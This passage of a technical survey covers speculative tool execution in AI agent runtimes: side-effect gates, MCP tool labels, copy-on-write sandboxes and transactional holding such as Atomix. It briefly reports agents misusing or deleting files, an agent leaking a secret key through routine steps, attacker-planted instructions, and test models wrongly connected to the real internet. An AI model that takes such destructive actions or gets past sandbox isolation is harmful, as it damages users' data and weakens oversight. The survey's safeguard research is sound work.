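Unlike a processor's rollback, compensation leaves the steps that went wrong visible. While the saga held the seat, another customer may have found the flight full and bought a ticket elsewhere, and releasing the seat won't bring that customer back. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of compensation methods, describes compensation as a way to handle cases where true reversal is impossible, especially when a system interacts with the real world.

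Sagas are also designed for work that someone has requested, which rarely needs compensation. A speculative agent would need it after every wrong guess that had an effect. In the tests of GPT-4.1-mini, the best score from past examples was 40 percent. A runtime that predicted charges with that accuracy would have to refund 60 of every 100. Few customers or card companies would accept that, even if every refund worked.

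### The Google Web Accelerator

The web has long had a rule that GET requests should be safe, so a program should be able to fetch a page before the user asks for it. But the effect of a GET request depends on the server, and some servers used GET to delete things.

In April 2002, web developers argued on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list about whether systems should rely on GET requests being safe. One participant wanted to warn against it. Prescod replied that the whole point of requiring GET to be safe was to let systems rely on it, and that search engines couldn't exist otherwise. Masinter wrote that safety was up to the server, but that servers should expect crawlers and similar programs to fetch GET data in advance.

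Three years later, Google released a test version of its Web Accelerator, which loaded pages before users clicked on them. Jason Fried (2005), who ran the software company 37signals, reported in *Google Web Accelerator* that users of the company's online organiser, Backpack, had complained that their pages were disappearing. Fried attributed this to the accelerator, writing that "Google is essentially clicking every link on the page", including links labelled "delete this".

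Backpack asked users to confirm a deletion, but it did so through a script that ran in the browser when someone clicked the link. The accelerator requested the link's address without running the script. The confirmation was supposed to be the commit point, but the server didn't check that the user had confirmed. Requiring a login didn't help either, because the accelerator worked from the user's own browser and had access to the links available to a signed-in user.

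Other pages from that week support Fried's account. Gruber (2005) quoted the post on the day it appeared. Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that 37signals had traced deleted accounts to the accelerator and blocked it within 30 minutes of working out the cause. Hicks also interviewed a programmer who was signed out of an email service every time he signed in, apparently because the accelerator followed the sign-out link.

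A reader of Fried's post suggested another explanation. Google was also storing copies of pages on its servers and had shown some people pages meant for other users, so someone may have clicked "delete" on a stranger's page. But Marissa Mayer of Google told Hicks that people who saw such pages didn't have the credentials to act as the other user. If she was right, the mix-up couldn't have caused the deletions.

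Mayer also said that the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because these often triggered actions. That rule wouldn't exclude delete links without a question mark. It may explain why another reader lost nothing when testing the accelerator on pages with delete links, though the reader didn't say what the links looked like.

Fried admitted to Hicks that deletions should technically use buttons instead of links, but argued that Google had to allow for how websites really worked. David Heinemeier Hansson, also of 37signals, pointed out in the comments that under the standard, GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve data, which discouraged exceptions without forbidding them. Bicking took the same side in *Breaking the Web We Have*. Others replied that 37signals had broken the rule that made early fetching possible. One of them quoted the standard's statement that DELETE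 is idempotent but concluded that deletion is "inherently not idempotent", apparently confusing idempotency with safety.

A reader found that Google's own blogging service, Blogger, also broke the rule by deleting comments through an ordinary link. Bicking later wrote that a new version of the accelerator no longer fetched links with question marks, which suggests that the original hadn't always followed the rule Mayer described. Bicking wasn't sure the change would be enough, because unsafe links were as old as the web and nobody was likely to repair all the old applications that contained them.

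## Is it enough to mark which tools may run early?

Many speculative agents let read-only tools run on a guess but hold back tools that write, a rule like the one Google's accelerator relied on. This is the simplest kind of side-effect gate, a rule that holds a call back until the commit point because of what the tool can do.

The self-predicting agent trained by Ji and colleagues needs such a gate because they assume that early calls leave the outside world unchanged. That assumption holds for searches and database lookups but not for orders, record updates or messages, so they expect whoever deploys the agent to separate the two groups. This rule also doesn't account for the information a read discloses, as Mohammadi and colleagues point out.

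### Holding writes while the user is still speaking

*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system built around this rule. The system is meant for voice assistants, which have to answer within about a second to feel natural. The model receives the user's words a few at a time and starts reasoning and calling tools before the sentence is over, so each early call is based on a guess about how the sentence will end.

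The researchers sorted the tools by hand, marking a tool as safe if it only reads information and unsafe if it modifies anything. Suppose a user says, "Email Dana that I land at ten on Friday, no, wait, I'm on the evening flight, so eight."

1. After the first few words, the model issues call 1, which looks up Dana's address. This is a read, so it runs immediately.
2. The model then issues call 2, an email that gives ten as the arrival time. Sending an email is unsafe, so the runtime holds the call.
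3. When the correction arrives, the model issues another call numbered 2, with the new time. It replaces the first version, which never runs. If the user had dropped the email altogether, the model could have removed call 2 instead.
4. The user stops speaking, the model makes no more changes, and the runtime sends the email.

Removing a call also cancels any calls that depend on it. If the removed call was a read that has already run, the runtime discards the result unless it has entered the model's context, where it can continue to influence the model.

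The runtime reaches the commit point once it has received the final part of the user's request and the model has signaled that it has finished editing. The model signals this either by issuing a call with a higher number than any before it or by pausing to wait for information. The runtime then releases all the held calls, and each one starts as soon as the results it depends on are available.

Neither condition amounts to approval. The first shows only that the user has stopped talking, and the second comes from the model. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how software asks for approval of destructive tool calls, doesn't count a flag set by the model as approval, because the model may have misread the task or followed instructions planted by an attacker. The gate by Hooper and colleagues keeps the agent from acting on half a sentence, but it would need a further condition to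 meet the airline rule of an explicit yes from the user.

Calls released at the right time can also be wrong as a group. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

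### The debt to processors

Hooper and colleagues say that processor memory systems inspired their gate, and they cite Yeager's description of the MIPS R10000, a processor that buffers writes until the instruction commits. A held email is much like a write in the store buffer. But a processor also lets later instructions read the waiting value, and an agent runtime can't do that for someone else's database. Suppose the assistant is holding a change to a booking and then looks up the itinerary. Because the lookup is a read, it runs at once and returns the old flight. The label that marks the lookup as safe doesn't show that its result will be out of date once the change goes through.

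The system still saves time on tasks that involve writes, because the model can reason and choose its calls while the user is speaking. Hooper and colleagues compared it with an agent that waits for the full request, using HotpotQA and TinyAgent, a set of multi-step tasks for a personal assistant on a laptop. They trained the two small models for the purpose.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy, waiting | Accuracy, speculating | Seconds, waiting | Seconds, speculating |
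|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime API | HotpotQA | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI Realtime API | TinyAgent | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HotpotQA | 68.6% | 67.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TinyAgent | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HotpotQA | 70.4% | 68.7% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TinyAgent | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The reported speed-ups are 1.3 to 1.7 times for the OpenAI model and 1.6 to 2.2 times for the small ones. Accuracy fell slightly in every row. The speech was simulated using timings from a synthetic voice, and the TinyAgent tools had artificial delays of half a second to a second.

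Real speech was much harder. The team recorded 177 usable requests from its own members, with "um", pauses and changes of mind. On these, the trained Qwen model's accuracy fell from 22.0 percent when it waited to 13.6 percent when it speculated, and Llama's fell from 19.2 to 15.3 percent. Speculation also made both models about four to five seconds slower in a small timing test, because they kept repeating actions. This is a poor result for the system, which lets the model modify and remove calls precisely to handle people who correct themselves mid-sentence. The gate can hold a wrong email until the user has finished, but it will then send the email if the model hasn't corrected it.

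### Acting early when confidence is high

A read-write rule also delays writes that the runtime guessed correctly. The runtime could instead run a write early if the guess looks reliable enough. *SPECMEM* tests this idea against a side-effect gate.

Its system guesses a tool call by finding the most similar earlier request in a user's history and proposing the call that followed it. The main model then checks the proposal. The system uses the similarity between the two requests as its confidence score, where 1 means they match completely.

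The researchers simulated streams of 400 calls and averaged the results over five random seeds. In each stream, 45 percent of the calls went to tools with irreversible side effects, such as moving money or deleting data. There were 14 of these unsafe tools and seven safe ones. The proposed call always repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user's target had changed. The researchers also gave each unsafe tool a severity from 1 to 10 and added up the severities of the wrong actions.

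| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions | Total severity | Correct unsafe calls run early | Safe calls run early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 124 | 800 | 41 | 214 |
| Confidence gate (similarity above 0.7) | 40 | 255 | 30 | 214 |
| Side-effect gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The confidence gate prevented about two thirds of the wrong actions. But of the 70 unsafe calls it let through, 40 were wrong, and some of those were of maximum severity.

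The side-effect gate never runs an unsafe tool early, so it can't run one wrongly. *SPECMEM* acknowledges that the gate's result of zero follows from this design. The simulation also estimates how many correct calls the gate delays, which is about 41 in each stream. Those calls still ran after the main model's check, so the user lost only the time that starting them early would have saved.

Both numbers depend on how accurate the guesses are. In the simulation, three quarters of the unsafe proposals were wrong, which is in line with the accuracy Li and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1-mini. If 90 percent of the roughly 165 unsafe proposals had been right, running them all early would have caused about 17 wrong actions, while the side-effect gate would have delayed about 148 correct calls. A better predictor therefore makes the gate delay more correct calls, so removing it becomes more tempting.

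The best evidence against the confidence gate comes from outside the simulation, in a replay of requests based on BFCL, a public test of tool calling. Wrong proposals had similarities of up to 0.9995, and a threshold of 0.9 let through 33 to 60 percent of them. A higher threshold would have stopped them all, but it differed from stream to stream, and nobody could have known it in advance.

Similarity fails here because it compares whole requests, while the mistake may be in a single input. "Pay Dana €50" and "Pay Dana €500" are almost the same sentence. A model's own probability for each input might work better, and the experiment doesn't rule that out. But even if a runtime acted only on guesses that were 99 percent likely to be right, it would still send about one wrong payment in a hundred.

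### Who writes the labels

With the side-effect gate, safety depends on whether the tools are labelled correctly rather than on whether the guesses are right. If one in ten of the 124 wrong calls per stream had gone to a tool mislabelled as safe, the gate would have let about 12 through. Atomix tests misclassification directly, but *SPECMEM* defines all the labels in its own simulation, so every one is correct.

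Researchers can do that for 21 tools. A commercial assistant may use tools from many companies, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, a server offers a list of tools, and a host, such as a chat application, runs the model and forwards its calls to the server. Since March 2025, the server has been able to attach four labels to each tool:

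| Label | Meaning if true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy something, as well as add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

The defaults are cautious. A runtime that follows them treats an unlabelled weather lookup as though it might delete something, and holds it, so the missing label delays the call but does no harm. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

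Many tools have no labels. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers they could reach over the internet, and 26.0 percent had none. The share rises to 47.2 percent without one publisher, which supplied 45 percent of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled servers that users install on their own computers and found no labels on 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, so whether a tool has labels depends on who wrote the server and hardly at all on how risky the tool is.

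Explicit warnings are even rarer. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1 percent of tools were marked as destructive, not counting those also marked read-only, on which the destructive label has no meaning. A runtime that held back only tools with a warning would let almost every tool run early. Instead, it has to hold back every tool that lacks a read-only label.

### Hints and contracts

A tool labelled read-only may not be read-only. The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), tells clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's C# reference, *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on labels from an untrusted server, which rules out using those labels to decide whether a tool may run early.

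The protocol's developers saw this difficulty when they reviewed the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

A tool can be mislabeled by accident. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which compares tools' descriptions with their code, notes that mismatches may come from documentation drift. For example, a programmer might add a "last viewed" field to a lookup tool and forget that the tool now writes to the database.

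The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog suggests a useful test for any new label: "Is it a hint or a contract?" A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A feature that depends on the label being true needs a contract, which the project thinks the runtime or another part of the system should enforce. By this test, a side-effect gate needs a contract, but MCP's labels are only hints. If a tool is falsely labeled read-only, a system that relies on the label for confirmation prompts won't ask the user about a call the model has chosen, while a speculative runtime may let the tool change something before the model has chosen the call.

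An operator can get closer to a contract by checking each tool and keeping its own list, as the operators of PASTE and SPORK do. This is manageable for a company that runs its own servers, but much harder for an assistant whose users can add servers whenever they like. The operator would also have to recheck a tool whenever it changed.

### One tool, several effects

Some tools don't fit a single label, even if every server labels its tools honestly. *SEP-1862*, a proposal to change MCP (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a tool called manage_files, which can read or delete a file depending on its input. The label has to cover the worst case, so the server must mark the tool as destructive, and a careful runtime would hold every call to it, including harmless reads.

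Under the proposal, a client could send the server a tool's name and intended inputs, and the server would return labels for that call. If the call to manage_files were a read, for example, it would be labelled read-only. The proposal became a formal draft in February 2026, and a Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether such labels belong in the protocol. The extra exchange would use up some of the time that speculation saves. It would also reveal to the server what the agent might be about to do, even if the agent never did it. The client would still have to trust the server's labels.

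*SPECMEM* also concludes that some tools need a decision for each call, and gives the example of a payment that is safe only if it carries a unique ID to prevent duplicates. The example is odd because such an ID can't stop a wrong first charge. The paper's definition of "safe" includes read-only calls and those whose effects the system can buffer or compensate for, so a charge might qualify because a refund exists. MCP's labels can't express this distinction. As Trofimov and Novikov point out, a runtime can't determine from any of the four whether it can stage a call, offset it later or find out whether it took effect.

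The problem is greatest for coding agents, which do much of their work through a terminal. A terminal command can list files or erase them, so any single label for the terminal has to be "unsafe". But Sui and colleagues found that a terminal command is often the predictable next step after a file edit, and a read-write gate would lose the time saved by starting it early. *AOSpec* (2026) describes a system that keeps some of that saving by running such commands early in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reverse changes to files and running programs. The system holds back only the effects that the sandbox can't contain.

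## How can file changes be tried in a copy and committed after checks?

A runtime can start a terminal command on a guess if the command can change only a copy of the user's files. The runtime deletes the copy if the guess is wrong. Even if the guess is right, it has to check the result before using it, because the original files may have changed since the command read them.

### Copy-on-write

These sandboxes use copy-on-write because copying a whole project for every guess would take too long. The copy shares everything with the original at first, and the system duplicates a file only when a program in the sandbox changes it.

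*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that keeps each sandbox's changes in a separate layer, which starts empty. When a program changes a file, BranchFS copies the file into the layer and changes the copy. When a program deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker to the layer that hides the original file. To read a file, BranchFS checks the layer first, then the original files. A commit applies the layer's changes and deletions to the original files, and an abort discards the layer.

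Creating a sandbox took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Committing a kilobyte of changes took about as long, and committing a megabyte took 2.1 milliseconds. Sandlock, a similar tool, can commit the captured changes, abort them, or keep them after the sandbox closes (*Sandlock*, 2026).

Copying files isn't enough if a program holds its work in memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies copy-on-write to running programs too, so two copies share each four-kilobyte page of memory until one of them writes to it. Cloning a running chip design tool took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds to save its state to disk and load it again.

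While training agents, the system in *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) copies the whole workspace (files, running programs and desktop) and runs a predicted tool call in the copy. If the agent makes the same call, the system keeps the copy. Otherwise, it returns to the workspace from before the guess. One pass through a set of desktop tasks took 20.8 minutes without speculation and 19.2 minutes with it. When the system also reused saved workspaces from earlier runs, the pass took 17.0 minutes.

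### From draft to commit

BranchFS makes the original files read-only while any sandbox is open, so the sandboxes can't go out of date. A speculative runtime can't do that, because the main agent keeps changing the original files while the guesses run. TomasuLLM, Yu and colleagues' system for coding agents, therefore checks every early result before using it. Its name and basic scheme come from Tomasulo's algorithm, which starts instructions as soon as their inputs are ready.

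Suppose an agent is building a program and will probably run the tests next. TomasuLLM then works as follows:

1. A small model drafts the next tool call, here the command that runs the tests.
2. A second model predicts the output, for example that every test passes. The first model can then draft the call after that without waiting, and the two can continue up to six calls ahead.
3. The runtime creates a private copy-on-write overlay and runs the drafted call in it.
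4. A tracing tool called Riker records which files the command reads and writes, and which files it looks for but doesn't find.
5. When the main model writes its actual next call, the runtime checks the early result. If the result passes, the runtime makes the overlay the official state, or repeats the recorded changes there, and gives the real output to the main model. If not, it discards the overlay and runs the call normally.

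Early calls can finish in any order, but the runtime commits them in the order the main model issues them, much as a reorder buffer retires instructions. The main model never receives a predicted output.

### The four checks

An early result has to pass four checks:

- **Same action.** The main model's call has the same tool, inputs, working directory and environment settings as the drafted one.
- **Unchanged inputs.** Every file the call read is still at the same version, and every file it failed to find is still missing.
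- **Valid observation.** The recorded output is intact and follows the standard form for that tool. The form leaves out details that vary between runs, such as how long a test took.
- **Effects that still apply.** The runtime can still apply the recorded changes to the official state and get the expected result.

The second check needs the trace because a terminal command doesn't list the files it reads. A two-word test command may open hundreds of files. A missing file can also affect the result. For example, a program might use default settings because it found no settings file, and if the agent has since created one, the early result is out of date.

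TomasuLLM's checks rely on Riker's assumption that a tool's output and effects depend only on what the tool reads, and that the trace captures all of it. A test that fails only after midnight would break the first part of that assumption. If the clock or a random number could affect a call's result and the runtime can't capture that input, it runs the call normally, but the runtime must recognise such calls first. The trace also covers only the processes that the command itself starts on the local machine.

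### A stale file and a wrong prediction

Yu and colleagues traced a session in which an agent was building a clone of Slack, the workplace chat program. The runtime drafted a syntax check of src/logic.js and ran it early. Before the agent reached that step, it committed an edit to the same file. The agent's next action still matched the draft, but the early check had read the old version of the file, so the runtime discarded the overlay and ran the check again on the edited file.

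The agent could have mistaken the early check's result, which applied to the old code, for a test of the new code, although the check itself hadn't damaged anything.

A wrong predicted output does less harm. Suppose the runtime drafts a test run, predicts that every test will pass, and therefore drafts a slower set of tests to run next. Then one of the first tests fails. The runtime can still commit the first run's result if that result passes the four checks, because it came from a real run. It discards only the slower tests and anything else it drafted from the wrong prediction. A processor does much the same after a wrong branch prediction.

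The second model's predicted output matched 65 percent of the committed results. Mismatches in that output ended 26 percent of the chains of drafted calls, and wrong actions, the most common cause, ended 36 percent.

### Calls that wait

TomasuLLM doesn't run the following calls on a guess:

- drafted edits, because their text depends on what the agent has read and a small model would be inventing it
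- restarts of a service, such as the server that the agent is testing
- checkpoints and final submissions
- network sends and other effects that the runtime can't hold back
- calls that depend on something outside the trace, such as a remote service or the inside of a database
- calls whose output has no repeatable form

Surprisingly for a system built on file copies, TomasuLLM runs an edit only after the main model has written it. The file changes it makes on a guess are therefore mainly by-products of other commands, such as the files a build produces.

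A test that talks to a running server also has to wait for the server to restart with the latest code. The runtime prepares the overlay in advance but doesn't start the test until the restart has committed.

Yu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. When the runtime never waited, it rejected 10.6 results per task because the server had been running old code, up from 1.1 under the original rule. When it waited for every pending write that might touch an input, it rejected no results for this reason but lost most of the overlap. Tasks took 58 percent of the ordinary time under the original rule, 68 percent without waiting, and 85 percent when the runtime waited for every such write. The runtime committed no wrong results under any of the three rules, because all three used the same four checks.

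### Speed and correctness

Yu and colleagues ran TomasuLLM on three sets of coding tasks. The last column below is their estimate of the speed-up with unlimited sandboxes, where calls wait only for results they depend on.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Time spent in tools | Speed-up | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 35% | 1.31× | 1.54× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 40% | 1.35× | 1.67× |
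| SWE-Marathon | 18 | 24% | 1.27× | 1.32× |

A speed-up of 1.31 means a job takes about 24 percent less time. Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks hit a six-hour limit, so for those the researchers compared how long each system took to commit the same number of tool results. Speed-ups on individual SWE-Marathon tasks ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 and were highest where tools took most of the time. A reimplementation of PASTE, limited to the next call without side effects, averaged a speed-up of 1.16 on these tasks.

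Speculation didn't change how often the agent succeeded. With and without it, the agent solved an average of 41.7 percent of the SWE-bench tasks.

The researchers also audited 4,010 records of the checks and found no case in which the runtime had accepted a wrong result. If errors are independent, finding none in $n$ cases puts a 95 percent upper bound on the error rate of roughly $3/n$:

$$\frac{3}{4{,}010} \approx 0.075\%$$

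This rate is low for a single call, but errors could add up over a long session. The longest task had 7,677 tool calls. If all of them ran early and the true rate were at the upper bound, about six wrong results would get through.

An audit might find no errors because it misses them, so Yu and colleagues also planted 20 hidden faults of seven kinds, such as a file that changed after the early call had read it or an output that contained a random value. The check for unchanged inputs caught ten faults and the check on the observation caught three. The runtime held three more calls until a restart and did not run the other four early. None of the 20 faults got through, but they were all ones the designers had thought of.

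Preparing and checking an early call usually takes one to three seconds, or eight to 12 seconds if the call needs its own copy of some data, so reads that take less than a second are rarely worth starting early.

The gain also depends on how often the runtime can use an early result. It accepted 42 percent of early results with the best drafting model and 22 percent with the weakest, which still gave a speed-up of 1.12. Yu and colleagues extrapolated a break-even point near 20 percent. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten recorded sessions, and the paper gives their speed-up as 2.05 in one place but reports a running time equivalent to 1.7 in another. If it is about right, an untrained guesser as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini was in Li and colleagues' tests would save no time in most settings.

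### AOSpec's stricter check

*AOSpec* records the version of the whole file system each sandbox started from, rather than tracing what each command reads. The runtime reuses a result only if the main model requests exactly the same action and the official file system is still at that version.

Both systems would reject the stale syntax check in the Slack example. But if the agent had only corrected a typo in the project's notes, AOSpec would still reject the check's result, while TomasuLLM would keep it because the syntax check never read the notes. AOSpec wastes more early work, but its check is simpler and can't miss a file. It doesn't cover inputs or effects outside the file system.

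The stricter check also lets AOSpec start a slow call several steps ahead without predicting the steps in between, as long as those steps don't change any files. Predicting every step is much harder. In AOSpec's tests, the chance of getting the whole chain right fell from 20.9 percent for one step to 2.4 percent for three. It also helps to focus on slow calls, because the 17 percent of calls that lasted at least a second accounted for 97 percent of all tool time.

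AOSpec reduced average running time by 11.8 to 32.5 percent, and the saving grew as the main model wrote faster. These figures come from replaying recorded sessions with calculated writing times, so they are less direct evidence than TomasuLLM's live runs. AOSpec makes tool calls early and also lets the main model continue from a predicted output, keeping that work only if the real output is identical. At a medium writing speed, early tool calls alone saved 7.1 percent, continuing from predicted outputs alone saved 12.0 percent, and the two together saved 17.0 percent.

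### Changes nobody wanted

TomasuLLM and AOSpec test whether running a command early gives the same result as running it at the normal time. If the main model itself outputs a command that deletes the wrong files, the early run can pass every check, and the runtime will commit the deletion.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved a permanent loss. The share is probably lower in ordinary use, because people are more likely to report serious losses than small ones.

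The YoloFS file system holds all of an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user commits or aborts them. The agent can't commit its own changes. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it took the changes for normal behaviour. Those changes were still in the staging area, so the user could reject them, but would first have to notice the damage that the agent had missed.

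### Where the sandbox ends

Discarding a copy undoes only the changes made inside it. Wang and Zheng state that BranchFS doesn't reverse network traffic or effects on devices when it abandons a sandbox. They add that a complete system would have to hold such actions back until the commit.

Network connections are also hard to copy. A remote server can't safely treat two copies of a program as the same client, and a duplicated connection might repeat an order or a message. Huang and colleagues' system therefore closes all outside connections when it copies a workspace, and each copy must open its own. The system can also restrict a speculative copy's network access.

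Copy-on-write doesn't protect secrets either, because reading a file doesn't change it. Once an agent has read a password, rollback can't undo that, so YoloFS can ask the user for permission before the read.

All of these designs depend on the sandbox being closed in practice, because checks at the commit point can't recall a message already sent through an open connection. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models were told in their test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

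## How can calls to outside services be held back or offset?

A sandbox can copy the user's files but not an airline's booking system, so a runtime can either hold back a call to an outside service until the commit point, or make the call early and offset it if the guess turns out to be wrong. Both ideas are older than AI agents. Atomix, a runtime published in 2026, chooses between them for each call.

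### The transactional outbox

An online shop has to hold back a message whenever one action both updates its database and notifies someone. If the shop sends the order confirmation first, the database update might fail, leaving the customer with a confirmation for an order that doesn't exist. If it updates the database first, it might crash before sending the confirmation.

*Pattern: Transactional outbox* (Richardson, 2025) describes a solution in which the shop's software writes the message to a table called the outbox, in the same database transaction as the order, so the database saves either both or neither. A separate program, the relay, then sends the messages in the outbox. If the relay crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it may send the message twice, so the receiver has to recognise duplicates.

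Several agent runtimes published in 2026 use an outbox, including those in *Mnemosyne* (2026) and *Authority at Commit Time* (2026). *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also checks the task as a whole while calls wait in the outbox. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks routine, but together they may publish the key. In tests on 45 workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14 workflows, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Chen and colleagues built the tests around risks that Cordon was designed to track, so the gap would probably be smaller on other workloads.

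### Try, confirm or cancel

An outbox is no use if the agent needs an answer before it can continue. For example, an agent comparing two flights may have to find out whether each airline will give it a seat. Some services can help by offering a temporary hold.

Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, describe a scheme called try-confirm-cancel, using a journey with a connecting flight on a second airline:

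1. The traveller's software asks each airline for a booking. Each airline holds a seat and returns a link to the booking, with the time at which the hold expires.
2. If both airlines have a seat, the software sends a confirmation to each link, and the airlines charge the customer.
3. If the second airline is full, the software cancels the first booking. If it sends nothing at all, the hold expires by itself.

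An airline can hold a seat for a limited time before it is booked. Authorising a card payment and capturing the money later works in much the same way. The expiry suits speculation, because a runtime that guesses wrong and then crashes ties up the seat only until the hold runs out. But the airline has to offer the hold, because a runtime can't add one to somebody else's service.

### How Atomix decides when to commit

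*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that combines holding and compensation and works with unmodified tools. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that identifies which resources a call touches, what class of effect it has and how to offset that effect, if possible. Atomix groups related calls into a transaction, which is meant to commit or abort as a unit. It doesn't predict calls, but it can manage those of several speculative branches at once. Yu and colleagues describe its aim as fault tolerance and their own as speed.

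In the May 2026 version, a transaction goes through four stages:

1. **Execute.** Atomix runs reversible calls immediately, including those that cost something to reverse. It holds bufferable and irreversible calls, and tells the agent that they are staged or queued.
2. **Seal.** When the transaction has no more calls to make, Atomix freezes the list of resources that it read or changed. If a later call tries to add to the list, Atomix aborts the transaction.
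3. **Check.** Atomix waits until no earlier transaction can still affect those resources. It then makes sure that nothing the transaction read has changed, and runs any further checks the operator has added.
4. **Settle.** Atomix runs the calls it was holding and accepts the reversible ones as final.

If the transaction aborts before it settles, Atomix goes through the transaction's calls in reverse order, dropping those it was holding and compensating for those that ran.

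The third stage depends on three terms. An epoch is a number that gives a call its place in a single order, and a transaction's epoch $e(T)$ is the highest among its calls. A scope is the resource that a call touches, such as one file or one customer's account. Each resource $r$ also has a frontier, a counter that can reach $e$ only after every transaction on $r$ with an epoch below $e$ has committed or aborted. Transaction $T$ may commit only when

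$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T)$$

for every resource $r$ that it read or changed. Because the frontier depends only on lower epochs, a transaction never has to wait for itself. Because each resource has its own frontier, transactions on unrelated resources don't wait for each other either.

The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agent's branches, moves the frontiers forward. When branches are speculative, it waits until it has chosen a winner and every losing branch has finished aborting, so no branch can commit while the choice is still open.

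### The Lisbon trip, committed and aborted

In Mohammadi and colleagues' travel example, three branches book different itineraries in parallel, because the agent has to attempt the bookings to learn prices and availability. The agent should end up with only one booking. The Lisbon trip needs just two branches. Branch A (epoch 1) books the morning flight, and branch B (epoch 2) books the evening flight on the same airline.

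1. Both branches reserve a seat. The airline allows cancellation, so the adapter classes a reservation as reversible and Atomix makes both calls at once.
2. Each branch writes an email telling Dana when the flight lands. Atomix holds both emails and replies "queued", and the branches carry on.
3. Neither branch has anything left to do, so Atomix seals both transactions.
4. The user picks the evening flight. Atomix aborts branch A, which means dropping its email and cancelling the morning seat.
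5. The orchestrator moves the frontiers for the user's airline account and Dana's mailbox to 2. Branch B has epoch 2, so it meets the rule. Atomix accepts the evening reservation as final and sends Dana the evening arrival time.

Now suppose the user calls off the trip at step 4. Atomix aborts both branches, drops both emails and cancels both seats. Dana never hears about the trip, but the airline has processed two reservations and two cancellations. If a cancellation fails repeatedly, Atomix records it for a person to deal with.

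The "queued" reply lets the agent continue, but it contains no result. If the only available ticket were non-refundable, Atomix would hold the purchase too. Any step that needed the ticket number would then have to wait, as with the deferred output that Wester and colleagues studied.

### The irreversible-send test

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix could keep an unwanted message from being sent. In each trial, a workflow prepared a message to a real mail or web endpoint and then had to abort for one of five reasons. They ran 100 trials for each reason, or 500 invalid sends per method. The table shows how many messages got out.

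| Method | Tool failure | Losing branch | Stale read | Veto before commit | Timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix with email mislabelled | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
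| No transactions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

Compensation alone, as in a saga, sends the message and can't unsend it. Checkpoint replay restores a saved state after a failure and reruns the steps, which sends the message again. In a companion test, every method delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything.

In each cell, either every message leaked or none did, so the results follow from how each method works, and repeating a trial 100 times adds little. They show that holding a message works if the adapter has classified it correctly before it is sent, which is the only case the test counts. They give little indication of how often something unexpected would go wrong in real use.

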